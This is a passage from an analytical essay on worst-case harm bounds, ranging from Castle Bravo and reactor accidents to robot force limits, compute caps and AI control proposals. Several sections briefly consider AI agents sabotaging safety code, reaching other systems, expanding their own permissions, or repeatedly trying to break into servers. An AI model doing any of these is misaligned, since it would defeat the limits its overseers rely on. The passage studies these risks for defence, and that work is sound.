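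Fast neutrons from the fusion reaction also split lithium-7, which produced tritium too. Splitting the nucleus absorbs a little energy, but the tritium releases about seven times as much when it fuses with deuterium. The designers had counted roughly zero energy from lithium-7, which made up 60 per cent of the lithium.

Checking the calculation may not reveal an omission like this, because the calculation is consistent and every number in it may be right. An earlier success can even hide the omission. The Mike test of 1952 yielded 10.4 megatons, about what its designers had planned, according to *Castle Bravo* (2013), a US government history. But Mike burned liquid deuterium, so it could not have revealed a mistake about lithium. Castle Romeo, a later test in the same series as Bravo, yielded 11 megatons. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) states that this was three times the prediction and attributes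 the excess to the same error.

The 4 to 8 megatons were a forecast, not a worst-case bound. For Mike, Los Alamos had given both an expected yield of 10 megatons and an outside possibility of 50. A proper bound for Bravo would have assumed that all the fuel burned, including the lithium-7, so nobody would have needed to know how readily lithium-7 reacts. The rule of assuming that everything gets out protects against this kind of ignorance only if the analyst applies it to every material present.

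Any bound is the conclusion of an argument, and the argument may be wrong. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) turned this into a formula. Let *p* be the chance of catastrophe that the argument gives, *q* the chance that the argument is flawed, and *r* the chance of catastrophe if it is. The overall chance is then

$$p\,(1-q) + r\,q$$

Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, the overall probability is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. A worst-case bound is the extreme case, because it puts the chance of anything beyond the bound at zero. All the remaining risk of exceeding the bound then comes from a possible flaw in the argument.

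Ord and his co-authors distinguish flaws in the theory, in the model built from it and in the calculation. Bravo was a flaw in the model, which left out a reaction even though the nuclear physics was sound. They recommend adding a second, independent argument, because two arguments are less likely to both be wrong than one alone. They also try to estimate how often arguments fail, partly from retraction rates in medical journals, but these are a weak guide to bomb physics or steel tanks. The evidence for tanks is better, because engineers have burst real ones and compared the results with the theory.

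### When the conversion changes

Bravo's planners also misjudged how the explosion would produce fallout. To add margin to their forecast, they allowed for 12 hours of significant fallout instead of 6, counted smaller particles than before, and widened the danger area by 15 degrees on each side instead of 10. But they assumed that the dangerous debris would come from a column 15 miles wide, reaching up to the stratosphere. They thought any debris higher than that would stay aloft or come down too late and too thinly spread to matter. The earlier Mike test had seemed to confirm this, since monitors accounted for only about 5 per cent of its debris.

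Bravo's cloud spread to about 100 miles across at the base of the stratosphere, and grains up to half a millimetre wide fell from it quickly. Within five hours, potentially lethal fallout was reaching uninhabited islands of Rongelap Atoll, 110 miles away. The planners had wrongly predicted that the inhabited islands would be safe. A correct forecast of the yield might not have prevented this, because even at 6 megatons they expected much of the debris to enter the stratosphere. They had allowed margins for duration, particle size and angle, but their error was in the size of the source.

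Fast reactors have a longer history of shifting conversions. These reactors run on fast neutrons and contain coolant and steel packed between the fuel rods. If the core melts and the fuel runs together, the chain reaction can speed up and release more energy. *The Hypothetical Core Disruptive Accident* (Simpson, 1975) emphasized that the accident has to generate this energy, which is not stored beforehand like the pressure in a boiler. Counting all the fuel as stored energy would give a bound too high for any containment building to meet, because fission of a single kilogram of plutonium releases about 80 trillion joules.

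In 1956, Hans Bethe and J. H. Tait worked out a more useful limit. They assumed, without estimating how likely it was, that the core had melted completely, the coolant was gone, and the fuel fell together under gravity all at once. The power would then surge until the pressure of the hot fuel blew the core apart and stopped the reaction. The energy generated up to that moment would determine the size of the explosion. General Electric's *Fast Reactor Meltdown Accidents Using Bethe-Tait Analysis* explains that American designers built fast reactors to withstand a "maximum hypothetical accident" of this type.

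The assumptions look as pessimistic as those in the report on igniting the atmosphere, but later work both raised and lowered the estimate. Analysts first equated every two million joules of heat above the threshold for blowing the core apart with a pound of TNT. A later method counted only the work that expanding fuel vapour could do, which is less than the heat. Then, in the 1960s, two British researchers, Hicks and Menzies, pointed out that molten fuel could vaporise the liquid sodium coolant. The sodium vapour could do substantially more damage than the fuel vapour alone. Other studies found that sodium remaining in the core would lower the energy because it leaves the fuel less room to expand. Pressure then builds up sooner and the core flies apart earlier. In a list of uncertainties for one American test reactor, Simpson described the exchange of energy between fuel and coolant as "very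 large" in both its uncertainty and its effect.

Arias and Parks (2014), in *An Estimate of the Order of Magnitude of the Explosion*, reopened the question for a different coolant by applying the Bethe-Tait method to a small 100-megawatt reactor cooled by lead. Ignoring the lead's effect on the reaction, they put the explosion at about 60 kg of TNT. But lead is much harder to boil than sodium, so it would stay around the melted fuel and reflect neutrons back into it. This would spread the power more evenly through the core and weaken the pressure differences that push it apart, so the reaction would run for longer. In their model, the energy grows with the sixth power of a factor that can approach 2, so the explosion could be about 64 times larger, or 3.8 tonnes of TNT. A less steep formula gives about 600 kg. They estimated that the reactor vessel could contain at most 422 kg, so it would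 survive the 60 kg explosion but not the two larger ones.

Petrović (2024), in *On the Physics of a Core Disruptive Accident*, reached the opposite conclusion about the coolant, that a reactor cooled by heavy liquid metal would release less energy per unit of power than one cooled by sodium. Petrović's upper bound is about 160 joules of fission energy per watt of normal power, of which only about 0.1 per cent would become mechanical energy. For a 100-megawatt reactor, that would be some 16 million joules of mechanical energy, or about 4 kg of TNT. The comparison with Arias and Parks's 3.8 tonnes is rough, because the accidents differ and the 0.1 per cent applies to one design, a Belgian research reactor called MYRRHA, but the two figures differ by a factor of about a thousand.

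Petrović's model is much more detailed, and I expect its answer to be nearer the truth than Arias and Parks's formula, which they present as a theoretical examination. But the model rests on no new experiments, and although its results agree to within about 3 per cent with those of an established program, nobody has validated either one for this coolant. Adding one process to the model, the direct heating of the coolant by gamma rays, cut the calculated energy by up to half. This is typical of an unstable conversion, where each careful study gives a different ceiling as the physics or the design changes.

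### Harm that does not come from the agent's own energy

Even a perfect account of energy would miss some deaths, such as the drownings and poisonings that Haddon treated separately, in which something blocks the body's own use of energy. Water fills a drowning person's airway and keeps out oxygen, though the water in a still pond may have no energy to release. Carbon monoxide takes oxygen's place in the blood, and cyanide stops cells from using the oxygen they receive.

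Energy can also rank such hazards in the wrong order. Burning a tenth of a gram of hydrogen cyanide, enough to kill an adult, would release about 2,500 joules, while burning a teaspoon of sugar would release about 65,000. For poisons, mass works much better as a bounding quantity, which is why EPA's worst case for toxic releases uses it.

One object can both release harmful energy and poison people. *Analyzing system safety in lithium-ion grid energy storage* (Rosewater and Williams, 2015) collects estimates for overheated batteries in a closed room of 50 cubic metres. Burning 110 watt-hours of cells, about two laptop batteries' worth, could release enough hydrogen fluoride to kill someone who stayed in the room for an hour. Filling the same room with an explosive mixture of gas would take about 9,700 watt-hours of cells. The two estimates come from different kinds of cell, so the ratio between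 them is only approximate. But a company that considered only explosions might allow 5,000 watt-hours in the room, about 45 times the amount that could release a lethal dose of hydrogen fluoride.

Barriers can also work against each other. In tests by the US Federal Aviation Administration, putting out a fire in a shipment of batteries let unburned gas build up and explode.

Microbes pose a different problem because the initial amount is a poor guide to the later amount. A bacterium weighs about a trillionth of a gram. If it divides every 20 minutes, it has about a billion descendants after ten hours, and the host has supplied the energy and material for nearly all of them. The bacterium's own energy therefore does not limit the illness, and a limit based on the initial dose would have to account for growth in every person the infection might reach.

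A match can do harm by releasing energy stored elsewhere. A burning match gives off about 1,000 joules, while the propane in a grill's tank can release 400 million. A command can release far more energy relative to its own. The electrical signal that opens a dam's gates needs almost no energy, but a million cubic metres of water dropping 50 metres releases about 490 billion joules. Software mostly does harm in this way. The energy account includes energy set off outside the system, so it can handle both cases if the analyst knows what the match or the command can reach.

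### Software and the equipment it commands

Nancy Leveson, an MIT professor who studies accidents in complex systems, has criticized energy models because they cover only physical energy. They leave out losses caused by mistakes in logic, such as when a program destroys records or pays the wrong person. Where energy does cause the damage, the model identifies what hit the victim but does little to explain why the controls did not prevent it. One example is the loss of NASA's Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999. A contractor's software supplied figures in imperial units, but NASA's software expected metric ones. No part had broken, and an inventory of the fuel on board would not have revealed the mismatch.

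Older methods of safety analysis have a similar gap. A *fault tree* starts from an unwanted event and works down to the combinations of failed parts that could cause it. Thomas (2012), in *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*, argued that this suits relays and valves but not software, which is unsafe when it correctly follows instructions that were wrong from the start, not because it wears out. Analysts often leave software out of the tree or put it in a single box marked "software failure". They handle human behavior little better. Thomas found that a real fault tree for avoiding aircraft collisions had omitted the possibility that an air traffic controller does not notice an alert.

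Leveson's alternative treats safety as a problem of control. Her method, *systems-theoretic process analysis* (STPA), replaces the flow of energy with the *unsafe control action*, a command that leads to a hazard in some situation. The analyst first names the losses to prevent and the hazardous states that could lead to them, then diagrams the control structure to show who or what gives each command and what information comes back. For each command, the analyst asks when it would be hazardous to give it, withhold it, give it too early or too late, stop it too soon, or continue it too long. Finally, the analyst looks for reasons a controller might act in one of these hazardous ways, such as a false belief about the state of the equipment.

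Thomas's worked example is an automatic train door controller. The command to open the doors is hazardous while the train is moving, and withholding it is hazardous if the train has stopped and is on fire. In both cases, the controller may have worked as its programmers intended. Thomas gave the method a formal structure in which each unsafe action combines a command with a context. If the context consists of whether the train is moving, whether it is at a platform and whether there is an emergency, there are eight combinations. A computer can list them all, but it cannot add a condition that the analyst didn't think of.

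Rosewater and Williams tried STPA on a battery system for the electricity grid and found routes to an accident that a conventional analysis had not identified. They thought STPA might also cost less, but said this needed more research. STPA does not give a worst-case bound, because it produces a list of unsafe commands and the rules that would prevent them, with no maximum amount of harm. It can help an analyst find entries missing from the energy account, but it cannot replace the account.

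MIL-STD-882E, the US Department of Defense's 2012 system safety standard, takes a different approach. According to the standard, nobody can reliably work out the probability that a software function will fail, so it instead combines the severity of the worst accident with the amount of control the software has over the equipment. The result is a level from 1 to 5, where 1 calls for the most checking.

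| Control the software has | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous: nothing can step in before harm occurs | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Semi-autonomous: a safety device or operator has time to step in | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Redundant: something else must complete the command | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Influential: it only informs a person's decision | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| No effect on safety | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

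At level 1, the developer must analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and carry out detailed safety tests. Level 4 requires only safety tests, and level 5 requires no safety work specific to the software. The severity of a failure depends on the equipment the software controls, so a fault in the same few lines of valve-opening code might be negligible on a garden sprinkler and catastrophic on a tank of chlorine. The levels determine how hard people look for mistakes. Looking harder makes an accident less likely but does not make the worst possible accident less severe.

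In a fixed plant, an engineer can work out how severe a software-caused accident could be from the energy involved. The software can act only through the motors, valves and heaters wired to it, and each has a known maximum power or holds back a known amount of material. For example, the worst command a program controlling the compressor on a workshop's air tank can give is to run the compressor without stopping. If the compressor cannot exceed a certain pressure, the tank's energy at that pressure is an upper bound on what the program could do to the tank. This bound holds whether the code is excellent, full of errors or written by a saboteur, so the engineer does not have to understand the program.

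This reasoning depends on a complete list of what the software can operate, and on physical limits that the software cannot change. The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine of the 1980s, had weaker physical limits than an earlier model because it relied on software for much of the protection that independent hardware interlocks had provided. Between 1985 and 1987, it gave massive overdoses to at least six patients. The beam had always been powerful enough to do this, so a worst case based on the equipment would have included the overdoses, but one that assumed the software worked correctly would have missed them. The list can also become incomplete if someone connects the plant to a new network, or if the program can get into other systems on its own, as some AI agents can.

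### Five conditions for a bounding quantity

These failures suggest what a quantity has to do before anyone can rely on it to bound harm:

1. **The account is closed.** The analyst has counted everything that could add to the harm, including what could flow in and what the system could set off elsewhere. Bravo's designers left out lithium-7, and a match needs very little energy of its own to burn down a house.
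2. **The amount is measurable beforehand.** A pressure gauge gives a reading before the accident, but the energy of a collapsing reactor core does not exist until the collapse.
3. **Each amount has a ceiling on harm.** Joules fail this condition for cyanide, and an initial dose fails it for a microbe that can multiply.
4. **The conversion stays stable as designs improve.** A better design may hold more of the quantity, which a new measurement will reveal. The danger is a design that gets more harm out of the same amount, as happened in the calculations when lead replaced sodium.
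5. **The ceiling is low enough to decide something.** The rest energy of a steel cylinder is a true upper limit on any explosion it could cause, but no one can choose the thickness of a wall from it.

A bound that fails any of the first four requirements may be false, while one that fails only the fifth is true but useless. Whether a bound meets the fifth depends on the decision. For example, a ceiling of ten deaths might be enough to decide where to put a factory but not whether to let visitors in.

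A tank of compressed air meets the first condition if the analyst includes the oil in the pipes and something physical limits the compressor. Fire from a neighbouring building is harder to exclude, so a strict analyst must either include the surroundings or state the assumption that there is no fire.

The tank does very well on measurement, because its volume hardly changes and the analyst can find out the supply's maximum pressure in advance.

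Whether stored energy sets a ceiling on harm depends on which gas is in the tank. Compressed air can hurt people through the blast, through flying steel or by knocking something over. The stored energy limits all of these, although secondary damage must be counted separately. Nitrogen at the same pressure stores practically the same energy, but it can also suffocate people. If a one-cubic-metre tank at ten times atmospheric pressure leaked into a closed room of 20 cubic metres, the nitrogen would push out enough air to lower the oxygen from 21 per cent to about 13, which is low enough to impair a person's judgement. A slow leak that releases its energy harmlessly could do this as well as a burst. Energy therefore meets the third condition for air but not for nitrogen, which needs a second bound based on the volume of gas and the size of the room.

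The conversion is also stable, because the energy of the gas depends only on its pressure, its volume and one property of the gas, in a formula that a better valve or a stronger alloy does not change. A carbon-fibre tank may hold gas at many times the pressure of a steel one, but the analyst will use that higher pressure to calculate a higher bound. The surroundings can still change the distance at which the blast is harmful, as Cain and Hail found when the ground reflected the wave. An engineer can allow for this by assuming the worst reflection.

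The workshop tank meets the fifth condition. Its ceiling is 1.2 million joules, which could damage eardrums about 3 metres away and throw fragments that a strong enough enclosure can stop. That is low enough for the owner to decide where to put the tank, how thick to make the enclosure and whether anyone may work beside it.

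## Using energy itself to bound AI systems

Some AI systems move physical objects, and an engineer can bound the energy of those movements much as they would bound the energy in a tank of air. A robot arm may run on a *learned controller*, a program whose behaviour comes from training instead of rules a programmer wrote. Nobody can list everything such a controller might do, but the motors' force is limited, and an arm of known mass and speed carries a known amount of energy whatever commands the controller sends.

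### Speed and force limits on robots

In February 2025 the international standards body ISO published a major revision of ISO 10218, its safety standard for industrial robots. The new version divides robots into two classes. Jacek Taczała, a product manager for industrial robots at Mitsubishi Electric, gives the limits for Class I as a mass of 10 kg, a force of 50 newtons (roughly the weight of 5 kg) and a speed of 250 millimetres a second. These limits apply to the robot's design. Heavier, stronger or faster robots belong to Class II.

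According to IBF Solutions, a machine safety firm, the controls of a Class I robot usually have to meet only "performance level b", the second lowest of five levels of reliability. The practical benefit of a worst-case bound is that if a robot's body can do little damage, engineers need less evidence that its controls will always work.

Suppose the moving part of an arm has a mass of 4 kg and travels at the Class I speed limit. Its kinetic energy is

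$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}mv^2 = \tfrac{1}{2} \times 4 \times 0.25^2 = 0.125\ \text{J}$$

This is roughly the energy of an apple that has fallen 12 centimetres. A more capable controller cannot increase that energy unless the arm gets heavier or moves faster.

The 0.125 joules covers only the motion at the moment of contact. If the motor keeps pushing with 50 newtons for another 10 centimetres, it adds 5 joules, forty times as much. If a brake fails and the 4 kg drops by a metre, gravity adds 39 joules. A complete energy account must include both. Energy is also the wrong measure for an arm that pins a hand against a table, because the arm can squeeze hard while barely moving, and so do almost no further work. For robots that share a space with people, the standard therefore limits the force and pressure on a person's body in a collision, as SICK's *More safety for humans and machines* explains.

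### Drones over people

The US rules for small drones, 14 CFR Part 107, use energy to set injury limits for flights over people. A Category 2 drone must not injure anyone as severely as a rigid object would by transferring 11 foot-pounds (about 15 joules) on impact. Category 3 raises the limit to 25 foot-pounds (about 34 joules) but does not allow flights over open-air gatherings. A 1 kg drone would gain 15 joules by falling 1.5 metres, but it might still qualify with a soft frame or a parachute, because the rule limits the severity of the injury rather than the drone's energy.

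Category 1 has no energy limit and instead limits weight to 0.55 pounds (250 grams). At Part 107's general speed limit of 100 miles an hour, such a drone would have about 250 joules of kinetic energy, about seventeen times the Category 2 limit. The exemption may still be sensible, because a light drone that crumples or glances off a person transfers only part of its energy, but it is not based on an energy bound. All three categories also forbid exposed rotating parts that would cut skin. Regulators needed a separate rule for this because a propeller blade can cut skin with very little energy.

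### Energy tanks

An *energy tank* limits energy more directly. Despite the name, it is a running balance in the robot's control software. The engineer gives the learned controller a budget, say half a joule. Many times a second, the software multiplies the force from the motors by the speed of the arm, which gives the power going into the motion, and deducts that energy from the balance. It can credit energy back when the arm brakes. Once the balance reaches zero, the software blocks any command that would add energy. The result is

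$$\int_0^t F(s)\,v(s)\,ds \le T_0$$

where *F* is the force, *v* is the speed in the direction of the force and *T*<sub>0</sub> is the budget. On half a joule, the 4 kg mass could go from rest to at most 0.5 metres a second, provided that nothing else pushed it.

The method has practical limits. Energy lost to friction never returns to the tank, so a long job needs top-ups. If the software adds half a joule while the arm is already moving with half a joule, the ceiling becomes one joule. The controller could also release all of this energy in a single knock, so the tank needs a separate limit on power. The calculated energy balance can be no more accurate than the measurements of force and speed.

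The tank also needs protection from the program it restrains, because both are software. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) considers this problem for robots whose code an AI agent has helped to write. In its safety case, the robots have physical output limits that the agent's code cannot override, and the agent has no way to change safety-critical settings, so the limit on force would hold even if the agent had sabotaged the code.

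### What a limit on contact leaves out

Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, proposes making physical limits a general foundation for robot safety. Hardware would restrict a robot's speed, force and reach regardless of the state of its software. Young compares this to a circuit breaker, which trips when the current is too high, and no argument can prevent this.

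Two theoretical arguments lead up to the proposal. The first is a proof that a simplified version of the task of checking one's own interpretation of a set of instructions is *NP-complete*. Computer scientists know of no method that solves every large problem of this kind quickly. The second concerns the meaning of "harm". Young treats the true meaning as a random quantity *O* and the robot's written specification as *I*, and argues that

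$$I(O;I) < H(O)$$

The specification carries less information about harm than is needed to settle what counts as harm, so some cases will always fall outside it. Young concludes that designers should limit the consequences of mistakes, since they cannot rule mistakes out.

For collisions, this approach can meet all five conditions for a bounding quantity. An engineer can list the motors, the moving mass and the height it could fall from, and measure them in advance. Injury research gives a ceiling on harm, better software does not make a motor stronger, and the limits are low enough to help decide whether a fence is necessary. Young describes ongoing work and gives no figures, but the robot standard already includes some.

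A robot holding a knife breaks the third condition. Fifty newtons spread over a padded surface might leave no mark, but the same force on the edge of a sharp kitchen knife can cut through skin. The knife changes how much injury a given force causes, even though the robot is the same. An installer who knows about the knife can allow for it, and Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* notes that the 2025 standard explicitly covers the parts a robot handles and its intended use. But a general-purpose robot in a kitchen could pick up a knife that no installer had considered.

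Force limits are even less able to prevent a robot from carrying out a harmful errand. A robot could gently hand a toddler a bottle of drain cleaner. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026) gives the example of a robot that serves spoiled milk because it has no sense of smell. A robot could also turn the knob of a gas cooker, which takes less than a joule, and a large burner would then release about 11 million joules in an hour. An analyst can include the gas in the energy account only by knowing everything within the robot's reach, which is realistic in a fenced factory cell and much harder in a home. ISO 10218 does not address the home case. According to ISO (2025), the part of the standard on robot design excludes service robots and consumer products.

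The forum post *Open Questions in Physical AI Safety* distinguishes *action safety* from *decision safety*. Action safety means not hitting people or using too much force, and the post argues that existing methods handle it well. Decision safety means choosing the right action in context, such as not putting a soft toy on a hot stove, and the post finds almost no safeguards for it. One of its examples is cardiopulmonary resuscitation, where a rescuer may correctly break someone's ribs. Chest compressions take several hundred newtons, so limiting a robot to 50 newtons would keep it from breaking a patient's ribs but also from saving the patient.

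The post also points out that stopping can be dangerous. If an energy tank cut off a drone's power, the drone would fall, with gravity supplying the energy instead. Robots running copies of the same model can also all make the same mistake at once. This hardly matters for light contact, because ten thousand people who each receive 0.125 joules are all unharmed, but ten thousand robots that all leave the gas on cause a much larger accident than one does.

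Young's argument about the meaning of harm applies here too. If no specification can cover every harm, a limit in newtons can't either, because it specifies only one kind. Young's best reply is that hardware limits are meant to complement software, with the hardware restricting what a robot can do and the software determining what it should do. That seems right, but it leaves the robot's tasks to the software, and Young's own arguments rule out a complete check of that software.

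### Electricity as a limit on computation

An AI system without a body still needs electricity, and physics does set a minimum price for some of what a computer does. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing information must release heat. For one bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the minimum is

$$E_{\min} = k_B T \ln 2$$

where *k<sub>B</sub>* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10<sup>−23</sup> joules per kelvin, and *T* is the temperature. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, this comes to 2.9 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules. A kilowatt-hour is 3.6 million joules, so it permits at most

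$$\frac{3.6 \times 10^{6}}{2.9 \times 10^{-21}} \approx 1.2 \times 10^{27}\ \text{erasures}$$

Landauer's limit sets a valid ceiling on computation, but the ceiling is too high to be useful. If each arithmetic operation erased 100 bits, the limit would allow about 10<sup>25</sup> operations per kilowatt-hour. Published estimates of the number of operations used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, are only about twice that. A regulator who relied on the limit could not rule out someone training such a model on the electricity a household uses in a few hours.

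Real chips are far less efficient than this. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, uses about 7 × 10<sup>−13</sup> joules per operation at full speed, roughly 240 million times the minimum for erasing one bit. A regulator could set a much lower ceiling based on existing chips, but that ceiling would fail the fourth condition, because each more efficient generation would do more computation with the same electricity. Landauer's limit does not have this problem, but it applies only to erasure. A computer that erased nothing could in principle compute with arbitrarily little energy, though nobody has built a practical one.

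Even a perfect limit on computation would not limit harm, since a program can delete a company's customer records with less computation than it would need to summarize them. *Toward a Universal Law of AI Safety*, another forum post, makes a more modest case for energy, arguing that it is "exogenous and finite", so every computing system depends on a supply it cannot produce. This is a good reason to keep control of the power switch. But cutting the power doesn't reverse a payment already sent, and it stops only the computers on that supply.

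*Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) proposes a chip that would slow selected AI work by a variable amount, between full power and none. No software could bypass the restriction. A working version would make a cap on computation much easier to enforce, as a reliable relief valve does for a cap on pressure. It would not show how much harm a given amount of computation can do.

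### A physical theory of intelligence

Fagan (2026), in *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence*, tries to connect computation with its effects. The theory defines intelligence as a ratio:

$$\chi = \frac{W_{\text{causal}}}{I_{\text{irr}}}$$

The lower term is the amount of information that the system processes irreversibly, for instance by erasing it. The upper term is the physical work that the system brings about, compared with what would have happened if it had stayed passive. Fagan derives it as

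$$W_{\text{causal}} = W_{\text{port}} - \Delta A_{\text{env}}$$

Here *W*<sub>port</sub> is the energy that the system itself puts into its surroundings, and Δ*A*<sub>env</sub> is the change it causes in the energy stored there. If the surroundings lose stored energy, the change is negative and the total goes up, so the formula includes energy that the system causes its surroundings to release.

Fagan proposes capping both the rate of this work and the rate of irreversible processing. The first cap would limit physical damage from released energy, since it counts everything the system triggers. But it fails the second condition, because nobody can measure the work in advance without knowing what the system will set off. Fagan gives the example of flipping a single bit that triggers a large automated action, much like the signal that opens a dam's gates. The harm is therefore still unknown,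 and the analyst has to supply a number for it, *W*<sub>causal</sub>. Fraud adds almost nothing to that number, since moving money takes almost no physical work.

The second cap is measurable in principle, but how much a system can achieve within it depends heavily on the hardware. Fagan simulated two devices that had to identify the frequency of a signal. One used oscillators that synchronize with the signal, and the other used an idealized digital counter that repeatedly erased its memory. Both identified every frequency correctly, but the oscillators were about a thousand times more efficient by Fagan's measure. This is a toy problem, and the digital cost is a theoretical minimum, so the exact factor means little for real AI systems. It is still a clear example of an unstable conversion, because a different design achieved the same result with about a thousandth of the bounding quantity.

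Fagan anticipates part of this objection. The theory caps work separately because an inefficient system could still have a large effect by running at huge scale. Fagan also presents the limits as a description of the conditions under which intelligent systems can remain stable, not as controls that software could enforce. That is reasonable for a research programme, but the safety section gives no value for either cap, so an engineer could not yet use them to approve or reject a system.

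### Energy levels and maximum damage

*Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) offers a more practical scheme, which rates the system that an AI belongs to by its energy level. In examples taken from the accident researcher Charles Perrow, nuclear power and space travel are high, small factories and transport are medium, and household appliances and computers are low. The scheme combines this rating with a *knowledge gap*, which is wide when people use a technology on a large scale before they understand it well. A table lists the level of damage and the possible victims for each combination of the two ratings.

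They also list each *target*, meaning each thing the AI can affect, and give it a maximum damage. To estimate this, the analyst imagines that a human adversary controls the AI component and is trying to do as much harm as possible. They applied the scheme to a robot vacuum cleaner, to Tay (a Microsoft chatbot that users manipulated into posting hate speech in 2016) and to HAL 9000, the fictional spaceship computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

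| Target | Energy level | Rating from energy and knowledge gap | Maximum damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vacuum cleaner's movement | Low | Low damage | $200 |
| Tay's posts | Low | Low damage | Loss of reputation |
| HAL's control of life support | Low | Low damage | Over $10 billion and four lives |
| HAL's control of navigation | Medium | Medium damage | Over $10 billion and four lives |

The energy rating puts a spaceship's life support in the same class as a vacuum cleaner. Turning off someone's air takes little energy, just as poisoning does, so energy fails the third condition here. The maximum damage column corrects the mistake, but the analyst filled it in by judgement, when a bounding quantity was supposed to provide that answer.

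Williams and Yampolskiy acknowledge how uncertain that answer is. For a component that controls the cooling of a nuclear plant, they describe one analyst who expects a lost day of production, another who expects the loss of the core, and a third who sees that the containment could also fail and millions of people might suffer. They therefore call the figure a "rough estimate". Even their estimate for the vacuum cleaner was too low. They had expected at most some knocked-over furniture and a ruined robot, but then added a footnote about a similar machine that caught the hair of someone sleeping on the floor, who needed paramedics to get free.

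Imagining an adversary helps because it stops the analyst from assuming that the software is benign. But they chose a human adversary partly because the true worst case might require a superhuman AI, so a system that found a use for its target that no person had thought of could exceed the estimate. Their best defence is that most failures are accidents and do far less damage than an attacker would. They found some degree of malicious intent in only eight of 92 incidents in a public database. The scheme also asks analysts to repeat the exercise for targets of very different sizes, which might have revealed the failed containment. A rough estimate may be enough for deciding which systems need a human supervisor or a conventional safety device. The scheme comes closest to meeting the fifth condition, but it can't serve as a worst-case bound.

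### Decision-energy density

The most explicit attempt to give AI its own kind of energy comes from Shu and Wei (2026), in *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility*. They define the *decision-energy density* of a person, institution or AI system as

$$\mathcal{E}^{d} = \lambda \times \iota \times \rho$$

where λ is the rate at which it makes decisions, ι is their average impact and ρ is their reach, the number of places where each decision takes effect. An assistant that makes 1,000 decisions a day, each affecting one customer by an average of $10, would score $10,000 a day.

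An operator can count the decisions and, with more difficulty, the places they reach, but can't count the impact in the same way, because it is the harm that a worst-case bound is meant to find. Using an average makes this worse. The assistant might send 999 harmless emails and then delete the company's only backup, and the operator would have had to foresee the deletion to put the right average into the formula.

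The formula gives a bound if something outside the AI limits the impact. Suppose a bank lets an assistant make at most 100 payments a day of at most $500 each. The most it could pay out is 100 × $500 × 1, or $50,000 a day, whatever it decides. But this ceiling is a limit on the software agent's permissions, set by the bank, and describing it in terms of energy adds nothing. It holds only if the assistant has no other way to move money.

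Shu and Wei's main result also concerns permissions. They multiply decision-energy density by φ, the fraction of decisions that the system may carry out without anyone else being able to reverse them in practice, and call the product *control mass*. Their boundary stabilization theorem has three conditions:

1. The AI has no authority over irreversible decisions, such as using weapons or shutting down critical infrastructure.
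2. It has no direct control of critical resources, such as large computer clusters or privileged passwords.
3. Its power to expand its own abilities or permissions grows no faster than a small rate that outsiders set and review.

According to the theorem, the control mass of any AI system then stays below that of the most powerful human institution in the arrangement. According to the proof, the first condition caps impact, the second caps reach, and the third stops the system from enlarging any of the factors by itself.

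This does not follow from the definitions. Suppose an AI makes a million small scheduling decisions a day, each with an impact of 1 and a reach of 1, and carries out half of them unchecked. Its control mass is 500,000. A board of directors that makes ten decisions a day, each with an impact of 1,000 and a reach of 10, has a control mass of 100,000 even if nobody can overrule it. The AI satisfies all three conditions and still has five times the board's control mass. In Shu and Wei's equations, the rate of decisions can also rise as computing power accumulates, and none of the conditions prevents this.

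The proof avoids this by restricting its conclusion to the areas that matter for human control. By assumption, the AI has no authority in those areas, so it is unsurprising that people have more. The theorem also does not quantify harm, and many reversible decisions can add up to a serious loss before anyone reverses them.

Shu and Wei have a good answer to the charge that they borrowed the word "energy" without the physics. They say decision-energy is not a conserved physical quantity and compare it to market power, which economists find useful although it has no physical substance. They also say the theorem does not make AI systems harmless, but claim that people can stay in charge without predicting everything an AI might do, as long as they keep irreversible decisions for themselves. That advice is sound even though the proof is weak, and it resembles how an engineer bounds a plant by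 its valves and motors without studying the software.

They also explain why such a boundary may not last. A company might first let an AI recommend actions, then carry out low-risk ones, then use more tools, then handle exceptions. Each step saves time and looks reasonable, while the loss of control is too gradual to notice. Small error rates also add up. If each action has a one in a million chance of contributing to an irreversible loss, and the chances are independent, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one of a million actions will do so. A company that relies on such a boundary would have to check it again whenever it gave the AI a new permission, just as the owner of an air tank has to redo the calculation after fitting a stronger compressor.

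## Inference compute and context length as limits

An operator can measure inference compute and context length exactly and stop a system when it reaches a set limit on either. This makes both easier to apply as limits than decision-energy density, whose main input the analyst has to guess. Whether either can bound harm depends on what it restricts.

To produce one token, a model does roughly two arithmetic operations for each of the *parameters* (the numbers adjusted in training) it uses. A cap on inference compute is therefore mainly a cap on tokens. It limits how long a model can reason, how many commands it can write and how often it can retry after a failure. A cap on context length restricts only what the model can draw on at each step, and neither cap limits what a single token can do.

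### Many tries at a small chance

Suppose that each time a model tries to break into a server, it succeeds with probability *p*. If the tries are independent, all *n* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, so the chance of at least one success is

$$1-(1-p)^n \le np$$

If *p* is 1 in 10,000, a thousand tries give a 9.5 per cent chance of a break-in, slightly below the upper limit, *np*, of 10 per cent. Ten thousand tries give 63 per cent, and a hundred thousand make success nearly certain. At a hundred thousand tries the limit still holds, but it equals 10 and is useless because no probability can exceed 1.

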